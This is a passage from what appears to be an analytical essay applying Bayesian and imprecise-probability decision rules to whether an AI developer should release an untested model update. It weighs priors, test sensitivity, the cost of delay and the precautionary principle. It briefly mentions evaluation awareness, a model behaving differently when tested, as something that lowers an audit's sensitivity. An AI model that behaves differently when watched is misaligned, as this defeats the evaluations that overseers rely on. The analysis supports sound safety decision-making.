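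The choice of comparison cases is a more serious problem, because different cases give different priors. The estimates based on fine-tuning experiments ranged from 1.3% to 15%, depending on how likely the training was to contain something bad. Someone could instead count OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If the update OpenAI withdrew was one of the five, the rate is 20%, though five updates are a tiny sample.

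| Prior | No test | After a clean weak test | After a clean strong test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | Release | Release (0.96%) | Release (0.07%) |
| 3.8% | Hold | Hold (2.8%) | Release (0.21%) |
| 5% | Hold | Hold (3.7%) | Release (0.28%) |
| 15% | Hold | Hold (11.5%) | Release (0.92%) |
| 20% | Hold | Hold (15.6%) | Release (1.3%) |

The choice of cases can therefore change whether to release an untested update. A developer could reasonably release one without a test if they have good evidence that it belongs with the safest updates, for instance because it involved no reinforcement learning and only well-understood data. Once an update has passed a strong test, the choice matters much less, because any prior up to about 28% leads to release.

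The test's sensitivity is also uncertain. At a prior of 20%, a clean result justifies release only if the sensitivity is at least 92%. If evaluation awareness halves the strong test's sensitivity to 47.5%, a clean result would not justify release even at a prior of 5%.

### Decisions with a range of priors

Suppose the company can say only that the prior is between 1.3% and 20%. The usual way to revise such a range, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, is to apply Bayes' rule to every probability in it. Before any test, releasing the update is worth between +0.35 and −9, and holding it is worth 0.

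Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989) gave a formal basis for judging each option by its lowest expected value across the range. By this rule, the company compares −9 for releasing with 0 for holding, so it holds. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* connects this rule with an earlier one from the economist Truman Bewley, under which one option beats another only if it does at least as well on every prior. Here neither option does, and Bewley suggested that people in this position stick with the status quo. The result then depends on whether the company treats releasing or holding as the default, and so on where the burden of proof lies.

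*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several such rules, including an optimistic one that judges each option by its highest expected value. That rule would favour releasing the update, because the highest expected value of release is +0.35. After a clean result from the strong test, the expected value of release is at least +0.35 under every prior in the range, so all three rules favour it.

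Lindley thought probability ranges were an unnecessary complication. He wrote that he had not yet seen a case where a single probability was inadequate and upper and lower values fixed the problem. A company could follow his advice and use a single prior by averaging the five in the table, which gives 9%. It would then make the same choices as with the pessimistic rule, holding the update until the strong test and releasing it if the result is clean.

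The two approaches can disagree. Suppose a company puts 90% weight on a prior of 0.5% and 10% weight on a prior of 10%. The average is 1.45%, so Lindley's approach favours release, with an expected value of +0.28. The pessimistic rule uses only the 10% prior, which gives release an expected value of −4, so it favours holding the update. Averaging makes better use of what the company knows if it has good grounds for its weights. If the weights would be pure guesswork and the harm irreversible, the pessimistic rule is more attractive.

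The pessimistic rule also has a version of the zero problem. If the range extends to 100%, it will still extend to 100% after any number of clean tests, as long as the tests sometimes miss a harmful change. A company applying the rule to such a range would never release anything. It has to justify the top of its range, just as its opponents have to justify the bottom.

### Unmeasured benefits and the cost of delay

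A company that puts a prior on unmeasured harm should also put one on unmeasured benefit. Peltzman's work on drugs showed how easily a regulator can overlook benefits that people never receive. In the example, the company should prefer releasing the untested update to holding it only if the benefit of release is more than 2.5, rather than the 1 assumed.

Even then, a test may be worthwhile. If the benefit is 3, releasing the update untested is worth 0.5, while running the strong test first is worth 2.59. A large benefit therefore justifies releasing without a test only if the test would take too long or cost too much.

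An update might also improve a model's dispositions by accident, since the effects of good training sometimes spread too. If such an improvement had the same 5% chance as a harmful change, it would have to be worth 30 to cancel the expected loss of 1.5. An improvement that large seems unlikely for a model that already behaves well, but is more plausible for one with a serious known fault.

Developers can usually estimate how much benefit is lost by delaying a release. Suppose people would use the update for six months before the next one replaced it. Each week of delay then loses about 1/26 of the benefit, so a two-week test loses about 0.07, less than a tenth of what the strong test is worth. The test would be worth running unless it took more than 22 weeks.

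Holding the update can also be harmful if the current model is worse than the example assumes. An update may close a security hole or stop the model from giving dangerous medical advice. If the harm from keeping the old model would exceed 1.5, the company should release the untested update rather than hold it, though a short test may still be better than immediate release. The OECD makes a similar point about climate policy, where waiting for better science can avoid wasted spending but also allow irreversible warming.

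A rule that made every developer wait would have wider drawbacks than one company's delay. Gans cites research finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. That is a reason to weigh the drawbacks and benefits of a general rule separately, because a calculation for one update leaves out the rule's effect on what developers try to build.

### Very large imagined losses

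With this calculation, it seems anyone could block a release by imagining a large enough disaster. If the assumed loss from a harmful change rises from 50 to 50,000, the highest acceptable probability of such a change falls to one in 50,000. At a 5% prior, the company would then need a test with a sensitivity of about 99.96%, far higher than that of any audit described so far.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a related objection to the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). In its strong forms, the principle calls for action against a possible harm even without proof that it will occur. Sunstein argued that this is paralysing, because acting and not acting both carry risks and the principle would forbid both. An article in Business & Finance says that the researchers and executives who called for an AI pause in March 2023 were following the principle. Their letter, which Gans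 quotes, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to develop shared safety protocols. That plan matters because a pause has option value only if people learn something from it.

Sunstein's objection is decisive against anyone who names a loss without giving its probability. The 5% in the example is the prior for a change that would cause a loss of 50. A change that would cause a loss of 50,000 needs its own prior, presumably a much lower one. If that prior is one in a million, the expected loss is 0.05, which is small beside a benefit of 1. One can just as easily imagine the new model preventing a disaster, perhaps by finding a software flaw before criminals do, and without evidence for either story there is little reason to give one more weight.

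Evidence that the model could cause a disaster in a particular way changes the decision. At a probability of one in 10,000, a loss of 50,000 has an expected loss of 5, which is enough on its own to justify holding the update. No ordinary test is likely to show whether such a small probability is right, so the company may do better to reduce the possible loss by restricting what the model can access, monitoring what it does and limiting who can use it. If those measures cut the possible loss from 50,000 to 5,000, the expected loss would fall to 0.5 and release would be worthwhile again.
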